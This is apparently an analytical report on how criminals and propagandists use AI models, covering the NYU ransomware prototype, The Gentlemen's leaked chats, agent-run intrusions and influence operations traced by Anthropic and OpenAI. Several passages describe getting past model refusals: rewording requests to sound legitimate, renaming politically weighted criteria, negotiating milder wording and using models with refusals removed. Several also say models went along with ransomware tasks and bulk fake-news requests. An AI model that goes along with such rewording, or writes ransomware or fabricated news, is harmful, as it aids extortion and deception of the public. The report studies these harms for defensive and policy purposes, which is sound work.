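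ESET (2025) found a program on the file-scanning website VirusTotal, named it PromptLock, and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. Most ransomware arrives with its code already written, but PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write code as it ran. ESET had seen no attacks using it and thought it was either a proof of concept or unfinished.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU). According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin. On 3 September ESET added a note about the NYU study to its announcement, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

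That claim was defensible, but it sounds like news about criminals, and the discovery wasn't evidence of what criminals were doing. Md Raz, the NYU study's lead author, told CyberScoop that the coverage had spread so widely because the program was presented as being "in the wild". A similar program, MalTerminal, also seems to have come from a security researcher or company, according to *LLMs & Ransomware*, a December 2025 analysis by the security research team SentinelLABS.

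An upload to VirusTotal shows that somebody has a file, but not that anyone has used it in an attack. Anthropic had relied on such uploads when it suggested that the Russian-speaking developer's malware might be in active use. Submissions from three countries are better evidence than one laboratory's upload, but they still don't identify a victim.

### What the prototype could do

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at NYU (2025) thought that ransomware was getting worse while AI was getting better, and wanted to know whether an attack combining the two was feasible. In *Ransomware 3.0*, they tested two OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They used a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred ordinary ones on each.

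On average, the smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. Both did worst on the controller, where the smaller model found 38%. The researchers suggest that the models recognised private documents more easily than technical files that matter only because the machine needs them.

Both models wrote a coherent ransom note every time. The smaller model usually produced encryption code that ran, but it implemented the encryption method correctly in only one of eight cases. An attacker could have worked around most of the errors by adjusting the decryption tool, but some errors of this kind could make files unrecoverable. The larger model got the encryption right every time.

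The researchers' experiment began after the attacker had already broken in, and it left out spreading to other machines, evading security software, negotiating and collecting the money, although they describe the prototype as carrying out the whole ransomware lifecycle without human involvement. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program won't work outside a laboratory. Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5. However, software was already one of the cheaper parts of an attack, given that access to LockBit cost about $500.

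OpenAI had trained both models to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers used no jailbreak. The smaller model never refused. The larger one refused between 68% and 86% of requests to extract the contents of sensitive files, depending on the machine. These refusals did little to protect the victim. They mainly made the ransom note less personal, because the attack could still encrypt the files without reading them. The larger model also refused a few requests at later stages, but none of those refusals lasted.

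So an attack can succeed despite a high refusal rate on one task if the attacker doesn't need that task. The researchers say they avoided commercial services partly because providers block requests related to ransomware and suspend the accounts. This counts in favour of the providers' safeguards, although the team did not test them.

Raz and colleagues also argue that this kind of ransomware would be harder to detect. The model writes different code each time, so security software can't recognise the code by comparing it with earlier samples. On the one machine they monitored closely, the program caused none of the bursts of activity that usually reveal ransomware.

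But it was quiet largely because it encrypted only nine files. An attacker trying to halt a company's operations would have to encrypt far more, which would probably cause the usual bursts. The program also has to contact a model, so the researchers recommend restricting such connections. They also suggest planting decoy files, since the program searches for documents that look sensitive.

### What The Gentlemen used AI for

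Better evidence about criminals came in May 2026, when someone leaked internal chats from The Gentlemen, a Russian-speaking ransomware-as-a-service group that emerged in mid-2025. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) attributes 328 publicly claimed victims to the group between January and mid-May, about 10% of the world total. Only the Qilin group claimed more victims. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analyses 3,366 messages written between November 2025 and late April 2026.

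The administrator, known as zeta88, said he built a control panel in three days by having AI write the code. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), he warned that users still need to understand what they are doing and be able to correct the result. He preferred Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for coding and technical questions. He also told affiliates to look up firewall details with AI instead of asking in the chat.

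Members used American chatbots too. zeta88 recommended GPT and Claude for writing to victims, and Ransom-ISAC thinks his casual tone suggests the practice was already established. The members spoke Russian among themselves, so chatbots reduced their need for someone who could write fluent English. The Gentlemen also seem to have made their logo with ChatGPT, judging by the image file's metadata. According to SentinelLABS, another ransomware brand, Global Group, has advertised a chat tool that it says uses AI to tailor messages to each victim's revenue and past behaviour.

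One affiliate was less impressed, and complained that the AI was giving him useless advice.

Most of the work that earned the group money apparently needed no AI. Ransom-ISAC found no evidence in the chats that AI wrote malware, automatically exploited security flaws or moved through victims' networks. Members got into networks through firewalls and remote-access equipment by guessing passwords, using known flaws or buying access from brokers. They then relied on a shared collection of hacking tools, many of them freely available, and a written guide to working inside a victim's network.

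The group's rapid growth probably owes more to the terms it offers affiliates than to its use of AI. Affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with 80% to 85% at Qilin. Check Point Research describes one negotiation in which the group first demanded $250,000 and obtained $190,000, of which an affiliate working alone would have kept $171,000.

The chats may understate how much members used AI, since someone who asks a chatbot for help has no particular reason to tell colleagues. The leak is also partial. Ransom-ISAC could use it to confirm only 66 of the more than 400 victims the group had claimed by then. Sophos, another security company, says it is unclear exactly how affiliates used AI. The chats are better evidence about shared systems, because members would have had to discuss those to build and use them.

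### The appeal of a model that never refuses

Some members were interested in open-weight models that other people had altered to remove refusals. One shared a link to such a model with the group, advertising it as having "zero refusals". Another, known as Protagor, suggested renting processors to run an uncensored model on stolen data. According to KELA, the idea was to search hundreds of gigabytes for important material and ways into other systems.

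Protagor admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." A timeline in Ransom-ISAC's report lists the processors as rented in April, but the report's detailed account describes only a proposal. Check Point Research likewise found no sign that the group had fully carried out the plan.

The group had already benefited from such a search. After stealing files from a British software consultancy, zeta88 used them to find information about one of the consultancy's former clients, a company in Turkey. The files included an internal document about the consultancy's work there, which the group used in its attack on the Turkish company. The group then publicly named the consultancy as its "access broker", hoping that the Turkish company would take legal action.

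A person had to make that connection, but a model could look for similar ones in every set of stolen files, including files in languages nobody in the group can read. SentinelLABS gives the example of a Russian speaker who doesn't realise that a file called "Rechnung" is a German invoice. An altered model would also be attractive for this work, because extracting private information from files was the task the larger NYU model refused most often.

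A commercial provider might refuse the search. The provider might also detect the search later and close the account, because hundreds of gigabytes of other people's contracts and medical records would stand out in a review. The group would avoid both risks by hosting the model itself.

### Refusals on the exposed servers

In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar reported on servers that affiliates of The Gentlemen and another ransomware group, INC, had left exposed. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) calls them part of an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem". According to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026), the seven servers contained stolen credentials, 46 builds of encrypting software and AI chats.

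The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while a coding agent carried out the break-in. The operators also used AI to track victims, stolen passwords and the progress of their campaigns. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

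This is much more AI involvement than the leaked chats show. The group may have changed its methods after April, or these affiliates, who choose their own methods, may have worked differently from the people in the chats. Familiar weaknesses still mattered a great deal. SOCRadar thought reused passwords did the most to extend the attackers' reach, and in one case a single password opened the victim's servers, backups and security management system. According to their own records, the operators had mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

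The coding agent relied on commercial models, which sometimes refused requests. The operator then reworded the request to make the work sound legitimate, rather than switching to another model. Switching should have been easy, because the operator reached the models through an intermediary that offers many of them. The repeated rewording suggests that it often worked, or at least took little effort.

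The Hacker News doesn't report how many requests the models refused or how many of the reworded ones succeeded. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether the refusals were a minor nuisance or prevented some attacks. Using an intermediary may have made the account check harder.

### Why a ban does not reach a downloaded model

The publisher of an open-weight model never receives the requests that people send to their own copies, so it can't filter those requests or close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can release a version with better refusals, but it can't change or recall the copies that people already have. A user who doesn't know how to remove the refusals can download a copy from which someone else has removed them.

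Criminals could previously pay for chatbots that sellers advertised on underground forums as having no restrictions. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was one of several. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that some of these services ran uncensored models, while others passed their customers' requests to commercial models with a jailbreak attached. A company could disrupt a service that secretly relied on its model by closing the account or blocking the jailbreak, but it had no such control over a service that ran its own uncensored model.

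How much a criminal gains by switching to an open-weight model depends partly on the task. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, which matters for difficult work such as finding an unreported software flaw. The lag matters much less for writing a ransom note, which a 20-billion-parameter model could already do in 2025. Later open-weight models will probably also have any particular ability that only closed models have now.

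The cost of running a model probably wouldn't deter a successful gang. The NYU team ran its larger model on a server with two professional graphics processors, and renting something similar would cost little compared with a $190,000 ransom. One member of The Gentlemen had already set up a powerful computer for guessing passwords, with a graphics card that could run a model the size of NYU's smaller one. The most capable open-weight models need much more hardware. Protagor's obstacle, though, seems to have been not knowing how to run a model.

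Some attackers may not need their own hardware or account. SentinelLABS describes a data-stealing program, identified by Google in August 2025, that used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for cryptocurrency wallets.

There are good reasons to release models openly despite these risks. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and security defenders can avoid the refusals that hinder them on commercial services. Independent researchers can examine how a model behaves and repeat each other's experiments, as the EFF argued when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The NYU study, for example, depended on open-weight models.

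A ban on open release would also prevent an attack only if the attacker couldn't do the same work with a commercial model. The affiliates whose servers SOCRadar found were already using commercial models, so a ban would probably have done little to stop them. A ban could matter more if commercial safeguards improve, because attackers would then have more reason to use open-weight models. SentinelLABS expects the most capable ransomware groups to adopt self-hosted models as standard once the tools for using them improve.

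If a criminal or propagandist can do a task almost as well with a model they download and run themselves, even perfect safeguards on commercial chatbots will prevent little of the resulting harm. Those safeguards are most valuable for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

### How much ransomware involves AI

A 2025 working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security reported that about 80% of ransomware attacks involved AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down after criticism from security experts.

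Any such percentage depends on what counts as involvement. The Gentlemen's administrator used AI to build a control panel, so one could count all 328 victims that KELA attributes to the group. Those victims alone would bring the worldwide share for early 2026 to about 10%. If the count includes only attacks in which a model ran the break-in, the chats add no victims.

It may be more useful to ask how many attacks would not have happened without AI. KELA counted 3,349 publicly claimed victims between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about 14.5% more than in the same period of 2025. The increase was therefore

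$$3{,}349 - \frac{3{,}349}{1.145} \approx 424$$

Even if AI caused the entire increase, it would account for only about 13% of the victims. AI's share could be higher, because attacks might have declined without it and some of the 2025 attacks may also have depended on it. But AI probably didn't cause the entire increase, since a new group could attract more affiliates by offering them 90% of each ransom, whether or not it used AI. The count also relies on criminals' own claims and misses many victims who paid before the attackers named them.

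The calculation also misses ways AI can make an attack worse without adding a victim, such as finding more damaging documents or writing a more persuasive demand. SentinelLABS concluded that AI was accelerating ransomware rather than transforming it, because it found measurable gains in speed, volume and the number of languages attackers could work in, but no fundamentally new kind of attack. The exposed servers are consistent with this, since the affiliates used familiar methods, but they show AI doing more of the work than SentinelLABS had described for most groups in December 2025.

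SentinelLABS considers knowledge of how attackers use AI "severely limited". Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports about their own services, and a little comes from victims who find traces of a model in an attack. The companies can't observe an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. If criminals move to such models, AI companies could report fewer cases even while criminals use AI more.

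## Fake-news networks that used Claude

A fake newspaper needs new articles every day, so chatbots are useful to propagandists. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Governments and state media ran some of them, while private firms, local political operators and an exiled opposition movement ran others. Most of the material drew little or no attention from real people.

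### Seventy newspapers and one agency

One network consisted of about 70 websites that looked like independent local newspapers. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents, and credited them to journalists who didn't exist. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

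Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting real news reports. The operator's instructions set the format, the length and the number of links to other pages on the same site, so that software could publish the articles automatically. These requirements were also meant to help the sites rank higher in search results.

The network rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic concluded that this was influence as a service, in which a company runs covert campaigns for whoever pays.

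Nobody has confirmed who the customers were. Some evidence suggests that one or more had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, for example, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, but the 318 articles about it make up less than 4% of the total. The rest may have served other customers or been padding to make the sites look like real newspapers.

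The network probably had about five months to find readers before Anthropic banned it, and it failed to do so. The operator registered the websites in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July, while the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before the network could build a real audience, but these dates suggest the company overstates how early it acted.

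A firm selling influence can make money even if its campaigns persuade nobody, just as GTG-5004 could have profited from ransomware that never earned a ransom, and clients may struggle to check what they have bought. Anthropic attributes another such service, a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and its dashboard let the user set the total number of artificial views for each target, such as a politician. Someone requested a million for the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The dashboard also recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them.

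This business existed by April 2025, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a service in which Claude decided when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes plans by Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

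### A hundred batches of invented news

An operation in Bangladesh made up its news, whereas the LKM network mixed rewritten news with original articles. One person in Gaibandha District ran the Bangladeshi operation to support the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

The operator wrote a program that sent requests to Claude through the developer interface. Each run produced 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude couldn't generate images, so the descriptions probably went to another company's model. Other software turned the stories into audio and video, and a separate program scheduled uploads to YouTube about a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, the output of 100 runs.

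The stories accused the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents and of wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator said they were for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted them "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Because the audience heard the stories instead of reading them, someone would have had to transcribe the audio before a tool could check it for machine-written text.

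The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic found videos matching the output on several channels but couldn't identify every channel involved. It found no evidence of a wider audience.

Claude wrote at least 300 fabricated stories for the operator, who asked for them in bulk, and the company doesn't mention Claude refusing any of the requests. The operator called the product fake news in private and in the program's name, but it isn't clear whether the prompts used that term.

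### Why a slant is harder to refuse than an invention

A model has a better chance of recognising a request like the Bangladeshi one. If the user asks for an accusation against a real party and supplies no source, the model can ask where the facts come from, or decline. Legitimate users, such as novelists and teachers, can usually accept a story that is about an invented party or clearly labelled as made up. The model may still miss such a request when the user presents the accusation as recent news, because its training may have ended before the supposed event.

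A chatbot has much less reason to refuse to rewrite a true story than to invent one. Suppose a city raises bus fares to pay for new buses. One article opens with a cleaner who can no longer afford her journey to work, and another with a pensioner who no longer waits an hour in the rain. Every sentence in both could be accurate. Newspapers, trade unions, political parties and public-relations firms routinely write such articles, so a chatbot that refused to help would be refusing ordinary political speech.

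The LKM articles were deceptive mostly because of facts outside the text. The journalists were fictitious, the newspapers weren't independent, and one customer was telling different readers opposite things. A request to rewrite one article reveals little of this to the model. Even a request for two opposing versions could come from a teacher preparing a class debate. The evidence becomes strong only when a reviewer looks at the whole account and finds that it supplies articles to 70 newspapers.

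OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar problem. Accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese technology company asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted these with links to real news stories about electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely make the same argument, so a rule against it would have silenced them too. The deception was that people in China were posing as Americans. The ChatGPT accounts also asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write. A false identity is often harder to detect from a request than an insult aimed at a named person.

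Some requests fall between slanting news and inventing it. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The Malaysian platform's news site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media after removing any sign of their source. A model has good reason to refuse when a user openly asks it to misstate how certain a claim is. But an editor could delete the warnings by hand in a minute, so the refusal would protect readers only if the operator was in a hurry or producing articles in bulk.

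### What operators did after a refusal

Claude refused some requests from the Malaysian platform's operator. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic doesn't say whether the refusals left any part of the platform unfinished.

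A refusal may have achieved more in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner reportedly founded. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring the journalists' articles. The operator scored the articles, then asked Claude which journalists to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

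The operator's most aggressive request was for material naming real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but a vague accusation is less likely to get a particular person arrested, unless the operator added the names later.

In OpenAI's case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the user's other reports described colleagues using open-weight models on their own computers.

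OpenAI also learned of the campaign because the user returned. Its investigators searched for a hashtag from the progress report and found the memes and videos, most of which had almost no viewers. The most-viewed copy of one YouTube video had four views.

These cases can't show how often refusals work, because an operator who gave up after the first one would leave little to investigate.

### Measuring how far the material spread

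Both companies rate influence operations on a six-category scale that the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). He argued that outsiders can rarely measure a change in opinion while an operation is running, because they don't know what the operators want, they have no opinion polls from before and after, and many other things affect what people think. But a message has to reach people before it can change their minds, and investigators can track where it appears.

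A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, the material either spreads to new communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the communities where the operators planted it. In Category Three, it spreads to new communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry it, and in Category Five, a celebrity or prominent politician repeats it. An operation reaches Category Six if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence.

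The table also includes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | Rated by | Where the material appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Chinese posts about technology and tariffs | OpenAI | Fake accounts on X | One |
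| LKM network | Anthropic | Its own websites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Fake X accounts, a news site and a YouTube channel | Two |
| Iranian exiles (MEK) | Anthropic | The movement's own media and supporting accounts | Two |
| Bangladeshi invented news | Anthropic | Channels on several video platforms | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Three |
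| United Arab Emirates campaign | Anthropic | Several social media platforms | Three |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Social media and Telegram channels | Three (low) |
| Rybar | OpenAI | Popular accounts on X and Telegram | Three (high) |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Fake news pages and regional news sites | Four (low) |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | OpenAI | Facebook pages and African news sites | Four (low) |
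| Central African radio | Anthropic | Radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. That seems closer to Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

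A campaign can rank in a higher category than one with a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet Rybar ranks below the Argentine campaign, whose Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The Argentine campaign reached Category Four because some regional news sites had published its articles.

The scale fits operations that want a large audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well for those that don't need one. One example is the operation run by the Iranian exiles. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Exposing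 one of those people could do serious harm, even though the operation rates only Category Two.

The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates also had a small intended audience of diplomats, who might matter more to such an operator than a large online audience. Besides running about 300 fake influencer accounts, the operator wrote testimony on the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, supposedly as independent witnesses.

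### Why broadcasters reached more people

Anthropic found that the material reached the most real people when state broadcasters distributed it. Radio Lengo Songo already had listeners, while a new website has to build an audience. People connected with Russian state media used Claude through four other accounts to turn newswire copy and Telegram posts into articles, captions and scripts. At least one piece was broadcast.

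One of these users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, amplified false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. The same story appeared in several Russian and Moldovan outlets, which made it look as though each had confirmed it independently.

OpenAI found that a Rybar-linked user had generated seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, a ratio of about 2,600 to 1. The account that posted the first had more than 600,000 followers and the other had 827, a ratio of about 725 to 1, so the first post got less than four times as many views per follower. This suggests that the existing audience mattered far more than the writing, although the comparison involves only two accounts and the posts weren't identical.

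An operation without its own audience can try to reach the readers of established news websites. The pro-Russian campaign in Africa placed articles on such sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he existed. An editor who had checked his credentials could have stopped the articles, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

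Reaching an audience is different from influencing it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence has to be measured as a change in behaviour, compared with what would have happened without the operation. By that standard, even the radio station, which had a real audience, is uncertain evidence of harm from Claude. It had existed since 2017, and its backers would presumably have broadcast pro-Russian material anyway, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. Claude probably increased the LKM agency's output much more, since few agencies could afford to staff 70 newspapers, but almost nobody read them, so the added harm may have been small.

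### What a model provider can and cannot see

A social media company usually discovers an influence operation after its material has started circulating. The company that provides the model may see the operation earlier, while people are still choosing targets and drafting articles, and may also see their intentions. The operator of the Bangladeshi livestreams, for example, wrote that viewers didn't know the news was fake, a remark that nobody watching could have read.

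Anthropic says it cannot see what happens after an operation goes live, so its investigators search online for the text. They found one article from the Sputnik Moldova case in a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and no other exact matches. But this kind of search can miss text if an editor has changed a few words, and printed or spoken versions may leave nothing to find. The companies' estimates of reach are therefore likely to be too low in some cases, and "no evidence of engagement" sometimes means only that investigators had no way to check.

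A provider also sees only what operators do with its own model. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote their website on social media, and the website contained almost no ChatGPT text. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying takes less effort than generating text, and it gave the site real scholarship. The site also listed famous scholars as its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at least three were the Council's own current or former experts, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

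In this case, a minor use of ChatGPT led investigators to a much larger deception. Outside tips also help. Anthropic found the Central African operation after hearing from researchers who track Wagner, and the Kenyan one after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on ChatGPT.

### A network with its own models

CopyCop, a covert Russian network, created about 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the network probably wrote its articles with two altered versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The network ran these on its own servers, so there may have been no chatbot account to ban. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

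Both models have 8 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smaller model in the NYU ransomware experiment. Rewriting news evidently doesn't need a more capable model. Even before this expansion, CopyCop was publishing over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. At that rate, CopyCop would have matched everything Anthropic counted from the LKM network in about two weeks.

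The generated articles sometimes contained obvious mistakes. One supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". But Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories regularly attract many genuine reactions, and some have entered mainstream political debate. It attributes this to the network's websites combined with a group of pro-Russian influencers who promote the stories, which fits the evidence from Rybar that distribution matters most.

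CopyCop also shows why refusing to invent stories would not be enough. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future examined, 29 had so far published only rewritten news from real outlets. The other six had carried CopyCop's own material or attracted mentions on social media. The most damaging stories, including faked interviews and a forged Ukrainian government document, probably came from Dougan or from people at a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The models were mainly used to surround those stories with believable news. A commercial chatbot that refused every request for a false story might still have written most of that news.

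Investigators can also find such a network by methods that work whichever model it uses. Recorded Future connected CopyCop's sites through shared servers, batches of registrations and throwaway email addresses, and Anthropic linked the LKM newspapers to one another in much the same way.

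## What a propaganda site gained from a language model

Two years before CopyCop's expansion, a Russian-linked site called DC Weekly was using a language model to surround invented stories with rewritten news. The site had previously run for more than two years without one, so researchers could compare its articles from before and after the change. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generative propaganda*, using the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

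DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to journalists who didn't exist. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. By then it had helped spread more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site's other articles were news taken from elsewhere, probably to make the site look genuine.

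### How the researchers dated the change

Wack and colleagues could trace every story the site published before 20 September 2023 to a small group of other websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. Searches for phrases from articles published from that date on found no match. Many of these articles still had the same facts, quotations and images as a story that Fox News or a Russian state outlet had published the same day. One article from 20 September included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

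This makes the date fairly certain. The notice is weaker evidence of which model the operators used, because a language model's output can name the wrong version.

The model let the site's operators use mainstream and foreign-language sources that hadn't previously suited them. They didn't need it to get cheap text, because copying an article costs almost nothing. Notes the model left in some published articles show that the operators had asked for a particular political slant. They also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

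### Output and range of subjects

After adopting the language model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had cut back sharply in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

To measure the breadth of subjects, they used a statistical model that divides the vocabulary of a set of articles into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy,

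$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and the figure rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics the researchers tried.

They concluded that the site was covering a more diverse set of subjects. But the average measures how much each article mixes topics, so it is weak evidence of variety across the site. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would have an average of zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence of breadth.

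A separate test showed that the site's topics had shifted. A classifier scored articles from June and October 2023 on whether they mentioned guns or crime. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could have contributed to these increases, but both remained substantial after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

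### The survey of 880 Americans

The extra output would be less useful to the operators if the articles had become less convincing. Wack and colleagues therefore randomly selected ten articles from each period, all related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the credibility of the website, each from 1 to 5.

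Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, and ratings of the site's credibility differed by about one point on a 100-point scale, but both differences could be due to chance.

The researchers found no sign that the model had made the propaganda less effective. That is a fairly strong result for a 2023 model, given that the articles it was compared with came from partisan and state media. But a survey with only ten articles from each period could miss a modest drop in effectiveness. Its respondents were also paid to read the articles, whereas most people who come across one can scroll past it.

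### What one site's history can establish

A before-and-after comparison can show how much a site changed, but it can't easily show why. Wack and colleagues had no similar site that kept copying articles by hand for comparison, and they acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. The two quiet months suggest that something else did change. The operators also switched sources, so the survey compared rewritten Fox News and Russian state media stories with copied Gateway Pundit and RT stories, rather than two versions of the same story.

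The increase in output more likely came from automation than from rewriting, since rewriting an article adds a step that copying doesn't need. The operators probably automated the whole process, including the choice of stories, when they introduced the model. They could have done this while still copying articles.

The study also has no readership figures. It can't show whether DC Weekly reached more people after September 2023 or whether the yacht story would have failed without the rewritten news around it.

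Automation left visible flaws in a later campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and found traces of the operators' instructions on 50 of them. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the mainstream French press. On average, 11% of the sentences in the propaganda contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press. The propaganda was also vaguer and more negative. These differences may arise as much because the articles are propaganda as because a model wrote them, since the study had no human-written propaganda for comparison.

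### Experiments with machine-written articles

An earlier experiment did compare machine-written propaganda with human-written propaganda. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was available, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably Iranian or Russian, had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, and then surveyed 8,221 Americans (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024).

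Among people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles didn't make the intended point. Excluding them raised the GPT-3 figure to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original.

Goldstein and colleagues also reported 52.7% agreement when a person improved the instructions and picked the best of the three articles on each topic. This figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers identified the best articles by their results in the survey itself. Some of those articles may have scored well by chance, and a propagandist would have to guess which would do best.

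Both these results and the DC Weekly survey indicate that, several years ago, a model could already write propaganda articles about as persuasive as those propagandists were using. Neither suggests that the model's articles were much better.

### Conversation and accuracy

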